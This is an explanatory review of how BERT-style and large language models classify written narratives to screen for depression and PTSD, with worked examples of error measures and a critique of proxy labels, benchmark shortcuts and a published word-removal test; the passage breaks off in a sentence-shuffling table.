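# Screening for mental-health conditions from written narratives with language-model classifiers: reliability and clinical risks

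## How a language model turns a written account into a screening result

Screening from written narratives uses a language model to identify people who may have depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or another mental-health condition, based on their own accounts of events and feelings. An account can be a forum post, a diary entry, an answer on an intake form or a transcript of speech. A model that assigns texts to categories, here usually "condition" and "no condition", is called a classifier. Its result is preliminary, so anyone it flags still needs a proper assessment.

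*Using large language models as a scalable mental status evaluation technique* points out that mental disorders have no definitive biomarker like blood glucose for diabetes or blood pressure for hypertension. Clinicians therefore depend heavily on what patients tell them. Listening takes trained people and a lot of time, so researchers have tried to automate part of it. Their classifiers often score above 90% in the researchers' own tests. In *Decoding Linguistic Nuances in Mental Health Text Classification Using Expressive Narrative Stories*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) reached 96% accuracy at distinguishing posts in a forum on anxiety and depression from personal stories in other forums. However, each post's label came from the forum it appeared in, and no clinician had assessed the writers.

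### From words to a flag

An invented account reads, "I keep replaying the crash. I have not slept properly since March, and loud noises make me jump." The model in this example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues developed at Google and described in *BERT* (2018).

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The software keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". The crash account comes to about two dozen tokens, counting punctuation and a special classification token that the software adds to the start of every text. BERT takes at most 512 tokens, but many developers set a lower limit because the amount of computation grows with the square of the length. Tang and colleagues chose 128, enough to hold about half of their posts in full. The crash account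 leaves about a hundred of those 128 places empty, so the software fills them with padding tokens, which an attention mask makes the model ignore.

In the smaller of the two BERT models, each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and the vectors pass through twelve layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention recalculates each token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens before and after it, with weights that depend on the tokens. "Crash" therefore gets a different vector beside "slept" and "loud noises" than it would in a sentence about share prices.

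After the last layer the classifier keeps one vector, that of the classification token at the front, as a summary of the whole account. The output layer multiplies each of its 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant, to get a single number $z$. A sigmoid function then squeezes $z$ into the range between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If $z$ is 1.2, the score is 0.77. Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn that score into a screening result. The writer of the crash account is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8, even though her account and the model are the same in both cases.

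### Where the weights come from

The smaller BERT has about 110 million adjustable numbers, or weights, which are set in stages, starting with pretraining. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in a text at random, blanked out most of these, and had the model predict the originals from the words on either side. Whenever the predictions were wrong, the software adjusted the weights. In a second exercise, the model predicted whether one passage followed another. The text came from a collection of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). Nobody had to label it, because the original text supplied the correct answers. After pretraining, a model captures a great deal about which words go together, but it cannot yet sort people into categories.

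MentalBERT (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is BERT with further pretraining, using the same exercise, on 13.7 million sentences from seven Reddit communities: r/depression, r/SuicideWatch, r/Anxiety, r/bipolar, r/offmychest, r/mentalhealth and r/mentalillness. This adapts the model to the way people write in such communities. The exercise uses no diagnoses, so the model does not learn which writers are ill. Ji and colleagues released it for "non-clinical use" and warned that its predictions are not psychiatric diagnoses. The model's download page on Hugging Face carries the same warning and shows 12,525 downloads in a single month.

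Fine-tuning turns either model into a classifier. Developers add the output layer and run the model on texts with known labels. For each text, the software computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the crash account scores 0.77, the loss is about 0.3 when the correct label is "condition" and about 1.5 when it is "no condition". After each batch of texts, the software adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. Tang and colleagues went through their training texts five times. Their collection of personal stories held 2,186 posts, and they used 70% of them for training, far less text than the billions of words used in pretraining.

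The classifier's score estimates how likely a text like this one was to be labeled "condition" in the training data. It indicates the writer's chance of being ill only to the extent that the label reflects actual illness.

Large general models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can rate written accounts without fine-tuning. In Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues' *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026), 108 people recorded diary entries of about a minute on the most significant event of their day. The researchers gave the transcripts to six commercial models with a prompt, a written instruction that named a domain of psychopathology and the signs to look for. They told each model to "respond as if you are the participant" and give a rating from 0 to 100, then averaged the six ratings. This method, called zero-shot prompting, changes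 no weights and needs no labelled examples. To cover another condition, a researcher rewrites the prompt instead of building the new dataset that fine-tuning would require. This matters most where labels are scarce, which is why Ignashina, Bondaronek and colleagues used off-the-shelf models for teenagers in *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors* (2026). Researchers still need some labels to check the models' answers.

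### Screening, diagnosis, severity and prediction

Screening is used to decide whether the writer of the crash account should have a proper assessment. A clinician then determines whether she has PTSD. In research, the clinician usually does this through a structured interview, which serves as the reference standard, the best available determination of who has the condition. Many studies use a weaker standard. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of depression screening, and nine of them used a short patient questionnaire, the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9, to decide who counted as depressed. These questionnaires are themselves screening tools, so a classifier that matched one perfectly would also reproduce its errors.

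In severity rating, the model estimates how bad a person's symptoms are on a numerical scale. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven large models on narratives from 1,437 people who had also reported the severity of their own symptoms. Ringwald and colleagues likewise compared ratings with self-reports and found an average correlation across people of 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Such correlations measure how well a model orders people from mild to severe, but they don't establish a cutoff for who needs an assessment.

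PREVIA, a combination of large language models, predicts which injured patients will develop PTSD, based on what they say in the emergency department about how they got there. *Predicting PTSD in the ED Using Patient Narratives* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that researchers recorded 145 patients at two New York City trauma centers within 24 hours of injury, and that clinicians tested them for PTSD with a standard interview a month later. Nobody could have diagnosed PTSD on the first day, because the diagnosis requires symptoms that last longer than a month.

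### Measuring the errors

PREVIA also provides real counts for the measures researchers use. It flagged 41 of the 43 patients who later had PTSD and missed the other two. Half of its flags were false alarms.

| | PTSD a month later | No PTSD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 41 | 82 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 61 | 63 |
| Total | 43 | 102 | 145 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags, here 41 of 43 (95%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 61 of 102 (60%). Positive predictive value, or precision in machine-learning papers, is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 41 of 82 (50%). It depends on how common the condition is, and 30% of patients in this group had it.

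Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, and it can be badly misleading. PREVIA correctly classified 102 of 145 patients (70%): 41 with the condition and 61 without it. A rule that flagged nobody would also get 102 right, but it would miss every case. (Psychiatric News gives PREVIA's overall accuracy as 78.5%, which must be some other measure, since it doesn't match these counts.) High specificity can also make a tool look better than it is. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) lists a study that prompted ChatGPT-3.5 to find PTSD after childbirth in mothers' accounts of the birth. Specificity was 0.99 and sensitivity was 0.20, so the model raised almost no false alarms but missed four of every five cases.

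F1 combines precision and sensitivity in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

The F1 score is 0.66 for the PTSD category and 0.74 for the "no PTSD" category. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.70. The rule that flags nobody has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, which is the main reason to prefer macro-F1 to accuracy when one category is much larger than the other. Both forms of F1 give a missed patient and an unnecessary interview the same weight, regardless of the harm each causes.

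All of these figures depend on one threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold, and readers can't calculate it from the table because the table doesn't give individual scores. Pairing each of the 43 patients who developed PTSD with each of the 102 who did not gives 4,386 pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the patient with PTSD has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A classifier with an excellent AUC can still do poorly in a clinic that sets the threshold too high or too low.

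### Where the tools would go

Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues' *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access* (2025) describes a hospital's use of such a system at intake in Kingston, Ontario. Some of its authors work at OPTT, the company behind the software. Patients on a psychiatric waiting list typed or dictated their story and filled in symptom questionnaires. The software, which included a classifier trained on more than 5,000 forum narratives, recommended a level of care, and a psychiatrist judged the same material independently. The two agreed on 72 of 101 patients, but the software identified only 3 of the 18 patients the psychiatrist considered severe. It rated another 12 as moderate, which on the clinic's schedule meant an appointment within three months instead of one. Waiting times in that part of the clinic fell from about seven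 months to two, but the clinic had also begun offering every participant online therapy, so the classifier cannot account for the improvement by itself.

Emergency departments attract developers because need is high and staff have little time. More than half of the adult patients in *Mental Health Symptom Screening Among Adult Emergency Department Patients* (2026) screened positive for elevated symptoms, but the usual questionnaires for PTSD risk take 10 to 15 minutes, which staff rarely have. PREVIA would use the answer to a question staff already ask. The idea is older than the current models. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation*, a systematic review, describes a suicide-risk model that researchers tested on recorded interviews with 37 suicidal and 33 non-suicidal patients in two emergency departments.

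Diaries would allow repeated checks on the same person. In *Using Large Language Models to Detect Depression From User-Generated Diary Text Data*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for depression in entries that people wrote in an app. Tang and colleagues suggest that clinicians could monitor patients' journals in this way as part of routine care.

The most ambitious proposals concern online platforms. Ji and colleagues imagine social workers using classifiers to find people who need early help, and Tang and colleagues propose searching online texts for people at risk who may not know they need support. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* has a narrower setting, a German crisis text line for young people, where users have asked for help. People who post in a forum have not asked for an assessment, and there is no clinician there to respond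 to them.

Morales Gil and colleagues conclude that such tools should complement clinical judgment, not replace it. Even in that role, a score can change whom a clinician sees first, or whether anyone reviews a case at all. Before a score guides care, at the least, the labels in the training data must accurately reflect the condition, and the error rates must hold among the people whose accounts the classifier will process. Researchers must also show that patients do better when clinicians act on the flags than when they work without them.

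## Deciding what the label stands for

A classifier's training labels determine what its score means. Researchers commonly use five kinds, listed here from weakest to strongest as evidence of illness: the forum where a text appeared, the writer's statement of a diagnosis, an annotator's reading, a questionnaire score and a clinician's structured interview. The weaker ones are often called proxy labels because they stand in for a diagnosis that nobody has made or checked.

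Suppose the writer of the crash account posted it in r/depression, and a research team wants to train a classifier for depression. Whether the team labels her as depressed depends on its labeling method.

| Label | What the researchers have | Her label |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | A post in r/depression | Depression |
| Self-declared diagnosis | No statement of a diagnosis in any of her posts | No depression |
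| Annotators' reading | Two of three readers see trauma but no low mood | No depression |
| Questionnaire | A score of 13, above the usual cutoff of 10 | Depression |
| Clinician's interview | PTSD without a depressive disorder | No depression |

### Five labels for one writer

A forum label records where somebody posted. These labels are easy to collect, since software can gather posts by the hundred thousand. If the crash writer had posted the same words in a motoring forum, she would have been labelled a control, a member of the healthy comparison group. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, point out that people who follow mental-health resources online include professionals, charities and caregivers as well as patients. The opposite error, counting a depressed person as healthy because they only post about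 football, is harder to see.

To find self-declared diagnoses, researchers search for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and remove jokes by hand. This still takes little effort, but it selects people who are willing to disclose. In *Validity of a self-reported diagnosis of depression*, Sanchez-Villegas, Schlatter and colleagues (2008) checked such statements among Spanish university graduates, who had been asked in a postal questionnaire whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with depression. Clinicians confirmed depression in 46 of the 62 people who had said yes (74%), and also found it in 8 of the 42 who had reported no diagnosis. Scaled up to the whole cohort, the question would have identified only 37% of people with a history of depression. Fewer than half of the confirmed cases were major depressive episodes. Only about a quarter of those invited took part, and they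 answered researchers privately rather than posting in public, so the exact figures may not carry over to social media. But the low sensitivity suggests that control groups may include people with depression, because many of them have no diagnosis to declare.

Annotators judge how a text reads, so they miss people who hide their symptoms and can mistake a gloomy style for illness. Several people usually have to read each text, which takes time. Researchers report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *The Topology of Recovery* (2026), three volunteers read each of 200 sequences of Reddit posts and judged whether the writer was improving. Their majority verdicts agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52) with labels derived from phrases such as "therapy is helping", and there was no clinical assessment to show which was right.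 Even perfect agreement would show only that the readers applied the same rule. The classifier is also given the same words they read, so it can learn their mistakes and still score perfectly against their labels.

For a questionnaire label, researchers have to contact people and get their consent, though answering takes only minutes. On the PHQ-9, people rate nine symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. The crash writer gives 3 each to poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating, and 2 each to appetite and restlessness. Her total of 13 is also the average score of people with major depression in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. But she gives 0 to low mood and loss of interest, and a diagnosis of major depression requires at least one of them.

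Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* that a score cannot separate symptoms of depression from similar symptoms with another cause. They cite a pooled analysis in which sensitivity and specificity were both 85% at the cutoff of 10. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 have major depression, that gives 85 correct "depression" labels and 135 wrong ones. If a classifier were trained on these labels, most of its positive examples would come from people without the condition.

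In a semi-structured interview, a clinician asks standard questions, follows up on the answers and considers other explanations. This is how the crash writer's sleeplessness gets counted as a symptom of PTSD. Fully structured interviews are cheaper because an interviewer without clinical training can read them from a script, but they don't allow for clinical judgment. The choice of instrument affects who counts as a case. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* compared the questionnaire with a fully structured interview in 4,483 German adults, and only 54.5% of the people the questionnaire identified as cases were also identified by the interview.

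Even a good clinician's label has limits. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, note that people move above and below diagnostic thresholds from week to week. An interview in spring is therefore weak evidence of someone's condition when they wrote a diary entry in autumn, and people near the threshold are easy to mislabel at any time. The main obstacle to using clinicians' labels is the time each one takes. Shani and Stade accept that collecting them may not be feasible at the sample sizes computational researchers need.

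### What researchers use in practice

*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) screened 2,472 papers and reviewed the 201 that used language models to detect mental-health conditions in real texts. All appeared between 2019 and 2024. Nearly three quarters concerned depression, and about the same share used English texts.

Of the studies, 66.2% used data from social media and online forums, including the 35.8% that used Reddit. Another 30.8% used material from clinical or semi-clinical settings, such as interviews, therapy transcripts and monitoring apps, and 5% used health records. Most teams had no medically affiliated author, and these teams used social media significantly more often than the others.

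Only 31.8% of the studies named a standard psychiatric tool or classification. The rest used methods of their own, such as keywords or forum membership, or did not explain where their labels came from. Trained clinicians supplied labels in 8.5% of the studies. In 60.7%, the researchers did not report the number of participants. This omission is serious because 10,000 posts could come from 10,000 people or from 200, and posts from only 200 people provide much weaker evidence of how a classifier will do with somebody new. Researchers questioned whether their proxy was valid in fewer than one in five papers.

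Researchers focused more on developing models than on the labels. BERT appeared in 61.7% of the studies and MentalBERT in 10.4%, and 81.1% used only models that had not been pretrained on clinical or mental-health text. Bleuze and colleagues found that authors rarely gave clinical reasons for their choice of model. Standard classification measures such as accuracy or F1 appeared in 93% of the papers, but people very rarely evaluated the models. In one exception, 50 medical interns rated a depression detector for safety, usability and fluency.

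None of the 201 papers described a rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting, and Bleuze and colleagues knew of no system among them in routine care. Many studies reused old data from people the researchers had never met. Some authors warned against clinical use, while others presented their systems as ready for it without such validation. The review is also limited because one person extracted the data and the cutoff at the end of 2024 excludes newer work such as PREVIA, whose developers used clinicians' interviews.

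Limited access to clinical data explains part of this pattern. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) found 45 free-text datasets from sources other than social media. None of the openly available English ones came from a clinical setting. A team without a hospital partner can use forum posts or sign an agreement to use one of a few shared collections.

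### eRisk and DAIC-WOZ

eRisk is a series of competitions, held since 2017, on detecting risks early from what people write online. As Bleuze and colleagues describe it, the first depression dataset held 531,000 posts by 892 Reddit users. The 137 cases had stated unambiguously that they had a diagnosis; "I think I have depression" was not enough. The 755 controls were random users plus some people who posted in r/depression without declaring a diagnosis. The crash writer could have been one of them, so eRisk and a forum-labeled dataset could give her opposite labels. Including such people makes the task more realistic, because a classifier can't succeed just by recognizing talk about depression. It also probably puts some depressed people in the control group. For a later task on severity, 20 Reddit users, and eventually 90, filled in a questionnaire based on the Beck Depression Inventory,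 another self-report scale.

DAIC-WOZ looks much more clinical. It contains interviews with 189 US veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area, conducted by Ellie, an animated character controlled by a person in another room. But its depression label comes from the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts. A "case" in DAIC-WOZ is thus a person with a high questionnaire score, whether or not a clinician would diagnose depression. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) also had to correct several transcription errors in the extended version, E-DAIC, where the label contradicted the person's own score.

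Another problem with the interviews is that models trained only on Ellie's words, which contain nothing the participant said, can do better than models trained only on the participants' words. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, found this with both a Longformer (a relative of BERT for long texts) and a graph network (which ignores word order). Watawana and colleagues repeated the experiment on more data, including ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 116 people. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

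| Interviews | Model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, development set (Burdisso and colleagues) | Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set (Watawana and colleagues) | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation (Watawana and colleagues) | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
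| | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The follow-up questions explain this, because they reveal the participant's answer. Ellie might ask any participant about a past diagnosis of depression, but she asks "how long ago were you diagnosed" and "do you still go to therapy now" only after a "yes". Burdisso and colleagues located the effect in the second half of the interviews, where these questions occur. The Longformer still scored 0.84 with only Ellie's words from that half, but fell to 0.60 with only her words from the first half. When they flagged only people whom both graph networks had flagged, the score rose to 0.90, the best text-only result on the dataset at the time.

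It is less certain how much this inflates other published results. The development set has only 35 people, 12 of them with depression, so a few changed predictions move the score a lot. On the 47 people in the test set, the Longformer did worse when given the interviewer's words, and the graph network improved only slightly. The ANDROIDS result is more troubling because clinicians had diagnosed those participants, which means a classifier can learn a shortcut even when the label is sound.

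Developers should remove the interviewer's turns, but some giveaways will remain in the answers. For example, one participant in DAIC-WOZ tells Ellie about being sent to a therapist, then a psychologist and then a psychiatrist.

### Proxy labels against patients

Ernala and colleagues ran an early direct test of proxy labels for schizophrenia. They trained three classifiers on Twitter data. The cases were followers of a schizophrenia support organization in the first, people who had declared a diagnosis in the second, and only those whose declarations psychiatrists had judged genuine in the third. They trained a fourth classifier on data from patients whose diagnosis clinicians had confirmed by structured interview, then tested all four on 20 other confirmed patients and 9 healthy people.

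| Training label | AUC in cross-validation on its own kind of data | AUC on confirmed patients and healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organization | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Declares a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Declaration judged genuine by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Confirmed patient | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier with the best result in development did worst on patients. Its AUC was 0.20, far below chance, and at its threshold it found only 2 of the 20 patients. It had learned to recognize people who discuss mental health as a social cause. The words "stigma", "illness" and "mental health" raised the score, while swearing lowered it. It therefore gave low scores to patients who swore a lot and a high score to a healthy person who joked about being mentally ill.

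The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 29 test subjects. The comparison also favors the patient-trained classifier. In the patient dataset, 99% of the posts came from Facebook, while all the proxy data came from Twitter, so some of the drop in performance may be due to the change of platform. The models were also simple, using word counts and word categories rather than BERT. Still, a high score against a proxy label was no evidence that the classifier could recognize patients.

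Practice changed little in the years that followed. The studies reviewed by Bleuze and colleagues date from 2019 onward, and few had clinicians' labels. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) still attributes the weak validity of such predictions to reliance on online behavior in place of clinical assessment. Shani and Stade suggest checking a proxy against clinical assessments in at least a subsample. If a team can't do this, they recommend a measure one step stronger than the one planned, such as a validated questionnaire instead of a home-made question. Shani and Stade also propose pooling the diagnostic interviews that university clinics already record. One part of an interview could supply the text and a separate part the label, and clinics could share numerical features of the language instead of the words.

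### Where a proxy label is enough

The case for proxy labels rests on scale, cost and privacy. Ernala and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting patients is slow, requires clinical partners and puts demands on vulnerable people, while public posts are plentiful and cheap to collect. Clinical narratives are also hard to anonymize, so hospitals have good reason not to release them. But people whose posts end up in a dataset have rarely agreed to it, which weakens the privacy argument.

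A forum label is adequate when the question is about forum use. In *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit*, Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) followed 6,337 users of general communities to see who would later post in a mental-health community, and 12.1% did. The outcome is where users post, so the label does not require a diagnosis. The best model combined wording with activity patterns and ranked 82% of comparable pairs of users correctly. Ahmed and colleagues treat a first post in a mental-health community as help-seeking and make no clinical claim about any individual.

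Proxies can also help researchers compare large groups, if they check the classifier on the texts they plan to study. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) examined people who said they had ADHD or autism. An existing symptom classifier, with a macro-F1 of about 0.9 on its own test data, assigned symptoms to sports banter with high confidence. Filtering out irrelevant tweets improved precision several-fold, but the sample still over-represents very active users who disclose a diagnosis.

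This defence fails for screening individuals. More posts reduce random error, but they do not correct labels that are consistently wrong in the same direction. In a dataset of a million posts from r/depression, the crash writer would still be labeled as depressed, and a classifier trained on it would learn to flag her for a condition she does not have. Developers can still use proxy-labeled text as a cheap source of early training data, provided they then test the classifier on people whom clinicians have interviewed.

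## What the word-removal and sentence-shuffling tests on BERT and MentalBERT show

A classifier trained on forum labels can do well just by recognizing a post's topic from words like "antidepressant", which a patient, a pharmacist or a worried brother might all use. Tang and colleagues wanted a tool that would also work for people who never mention mental health, so they deleted topic words from their test posts and measured the loss of accuracy. They also shuffled sentences to see how much their models relied on narrative order. They concluded that MentalBERT depends on topic words, whereas BERT captures subtler features of language. Their figures do not support this contrast, and neither test could have shown that a model recognizes depression.

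### The posts and the baseline results

The positive examples all came from r/AnxietyDepression. Tang and colleagues describe the writers as having "self-declared" disorders, but they labeled them by forum. One set of controls consisted of personal stories from r/IamA, r/relationship and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge who was wrong in a quarrel. The other consisted of posts from three food forums, such as r/cooking. The personal stories are a harder and better comparison because both groups are writing about their own lives. The researchers removed stories without first-person pronouns, very short posts and posts with links, then checked the rest by hand.

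| Controls | Posts for training and validation | Average words per post | Test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food posts | 2,721 | 99 | 3,562 |
| Personal stories | 2,186 | 145 | 3,070 |
| Both | 3,836 | 122 | 3,976 |

The same 1,076 posts from r/AnxietyDepression appear in all three training collections. The researchers built the test sets from new posts, half of them positive. They fine-tuned BERT and MentalBERT with input limits of 10, 64, 128 and 300 tokens, and compared them with five simple models that only count words. The table gives accuracy on the test posts.

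| Model | Food posts | Personal stories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 10 tokens | 86% | 83% | 82% |
| BERT, 64 tokens | 99% | 94% | 95% |
| BERT, 128 tokens | 99% | 96% | 96% |
| BERT, 300 tokens | 99% | 96% | 94% |
| MentalBERT, 10 tokens | 86% | 80% | 81% |
| MentalBERT, 64 tokens | 98% | 92% | 94% |
| MentalBERT, 128 tokens | 99% | 96% | 96% |
| MentalBERT, 300 tokens | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Five word-count models | 97–99% | 93–95% | 90–93% |

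When limited to ten tokens, little more than the opening words of a post, BERT still classified 83% of the personal-story set correctly. Accuracy stopped improving at 128 tokens, and Tang and colleagues suspect that padding interferes with classification at 300.

The last row shows that vocabulary alone is nearly enough to separate these forums. A model that counts single words can't tell "my mother hurt my sister" from "my sister hurt my mother", yet the best of the five came within a point of BERT on personal stories and was three points behind on the mixed set.

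### Removing ten topic words

Tang and colleagues used word clouds to pick ten key words from each training set, and added variants of those words. They either deleted these words from the test posts or replaced each one with "nothing". In their example, "i have very good relationship with my friend" becomes "i have very good with my". Word clouds show frequent words, which are not necessarily the ones a classifier relies on. "Relationship" and "friend" also seem more typical of the control forums than of r/AnxietyDepression.

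The next table shows the effect on accuracy, in percent, for the two language models with 128 tokens and for logistic regression, one of the word-count models.

| Test posts | Model | Original | Words deleted | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal stories | BERT | 95.9 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| | MentalBERT | 96.0 | 95.4 | 95.3 |
| | Logistic regression | 93.7 | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| Both kinds of controls | BERT | 95.9 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
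| | MentalBERT | 96.2 | 95.1 | 94.3 |
| | Logistic regression | 90.3 | 87.0 | 86.5 |

On personal stories, deletion cost BERT and MentalBERT 0.6 points each, or about 18 posts out of 3,070. The sampling error of a single accuracy figure is about that large. At 96% accuracy, the 95% margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{3070}} \approx 0.007$$

so another 3,070 posts from the same forums could easily have given a result 0.7 points higher or lower.

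A before-and-after comparison on the same posts can detect smaller changes than this, depending on how many answers changed. A net loss of 18 correct answers would be unlikely to arise by chance if deletion made 18 correct answers wrong and changed nothing else, but it could plausibly arise by chance if deletion made 59 wrong and corrected 41. Tang and colleagues do not report these counts. In any case, the two models lost the same amount of accuracy, so there is no difference between the losses to explain.

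The claimed contrast between MentalBERT and BERT rests on p-values from paired t-tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the manipulation had no effect. For deletion on personal stories, it was below 0.01 for MentalBERT and 0.84 for BERT. But these tests can't have measured lost accuracy. Even if deletion had changed whether each post was classified correctly, BERT's net loss would give a t statistic of at least 0.27, allowing for rounding, while the reported absolute value is 0.20. Logistic regression gained 0.2 points and still counts as significantly affected (p = 0.03).

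The tests most likely compared how often, or how confidently, a model predicted "depression" before and after the deletion. If so, MentalBERT's predictions shifted mainly in one direction, while BERT's shifts roughly cancelled out. A one-directional shift would matter to a clinic because it changes how many people the classifier flags, but it doesn't show that MentalBERT depends on topic words more than BERT does.

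The contrast also does not hold across the other results. On the mixed set, deleting the words lowered BERT's score slightly more than MentalBERT's (1.3 points against 1.1), and BERT's drop was significant (p = 0.03). When the researchers replaced the words instead of deleting them, MentalBERT's result on personal stories was not significant (p = 0.25).

Logistic regression uses only words, yet deleting ten of them and their variants did not lower its accuracy on personal stories. Stable accuracy after word removal is therefore not evidence that a model has learned something subtler than vocabulary. Logistic regression could use up to 5,000 terms, many of which carry the same information. For example, in the invented sentence "My psychiatrist thinks the anxiety is back, so she doubled my sertraline," the words "psychiatrist" and "sertraline" still indicate the topic after "anxiety" is removed.

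### When the topic is the label

In a dataset like this one, a post's topic is almost the same as its label. A healthy charity worker who posts in r/AnxietyDepression counts as a case, and a depressed man who asks r/AmItheAsshole about his flatmate counts as a control. Scored against these labels, a classifier that recognized depression perfectly would get both posts wrong, while one that recognized only the topic would get both right.

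The results on other forums fit this explanation. Tang and colleagues tested the models they had trained on r/AnxietyDepression and personal stories with posts about other conditions. BERT scored 95.7% on posts from r/Anxiety, 96.2% on r/SuicideWatch and 96.0% on r/Bipolar, compared with 95.9% on its original task. MentalBERT did slightly better on r/Bipolar (96.7%) than on the forum it was trained on (96.0%). The researchers see this as a sign that several disorders share linguistic features. Some shared features may exist, since many people with bipolar disorder have depressive episodes. But a classifier that only detected talk about mental health would produce the same pattern, and a clinic couldn't use it to tell one condition from another.

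Other researchers have masked many more words, with control groups who wrote about everyday subjects, and still lost little accuracy. In *MATCHA*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a word-count model on posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform, to separate users of communities for seven disorders from controls. They found the controls by searching for everyday words such as "breakfast" and "shopping". Masking disorder names and clinical terms lowered the average macro-F1 only from 0.953 to 0.936 on community posts. On posts from users' personal timelines, where fewer than 5% contained such a term, it fell from 0.842 to 0.833. Even a word-count model can therefore sort people by community without the most obvious clues, but Jin and colleagues stress that it predicts membership of these groups and not a diagnosis.

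Utsa (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from a similar result for anxiety. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* compared posts from anxiety forums with posts from r/AskReddit and r/CasualConversation. Disorder terms appeared in 71.9% of the anxiety posts and 0.7% of the controls, yet masking them in both training and test data lowered F1 by only about 0.6 points. Utsa concludes that the model picks up psychological signals, above all heightened attention to oneself. However, the model used just 13 summary features, such as sentiment, length and the number of first-person pronouns. None of these counts disorder terms, so masking the terms changed little in the model's input. Pronoun counts alone gave an F1 of 87.0%, against 89.3% for the full model. People in r/AskReddit mostly post questions for others to answer, which gives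 them little reason to write "I" or "my", so the pronoun counts may only distinguish personal accounts from questions.

Masking words also leaves other clues in place, some unrelated to psychology. In the data for *Advancing Mental Disorder Detection* (2025), links appeared in 3.0% of mental-health posts and 26.1% of control posts, and the mental-health posts were about 50% longer. Tang and colleagues avoided the first clue by removing posts with links.

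The source of the labels also affects how much topic words help. Hassan (2026), in *The Divergence Hypothesis*, trained simple models to detect stress in short posts, using spelling patterns that capture vocabulary, features of style such as sentence rhythm and negation, or both. When human readers had labeled the posts, adding vocabulary to a style-based model lowered macro-F1 by 0.072 on average. When the labels were automatic, based on signals such as a self-declared diagnosis or the forum used, adding vocabulary raised macro-F1 by 0.020 on average, though it helped on the Twitter dataset and hurt on the Reddit one. The comparison within Twitter, which holds the platform constant, still supports the view that automatic labels let models score better by matching keywords.

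### Shuffling the sentences

Tang and colleagues shuffled sentences in two ways. Within-post shuffling randomizes the order of sentences within each post. Cross-post shuffling pools the sentences of all posts with the same label and redistributes them into new posts, so a single post may contain sentences from many people. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Controls | Original | Shuffled within posts | Shuffled across posts |
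|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Food posts | 99.3 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| BERT | Personal stories | 95.9 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| MentalBERT | Personal stories | 96.0 | 94.6 | 96.7 |

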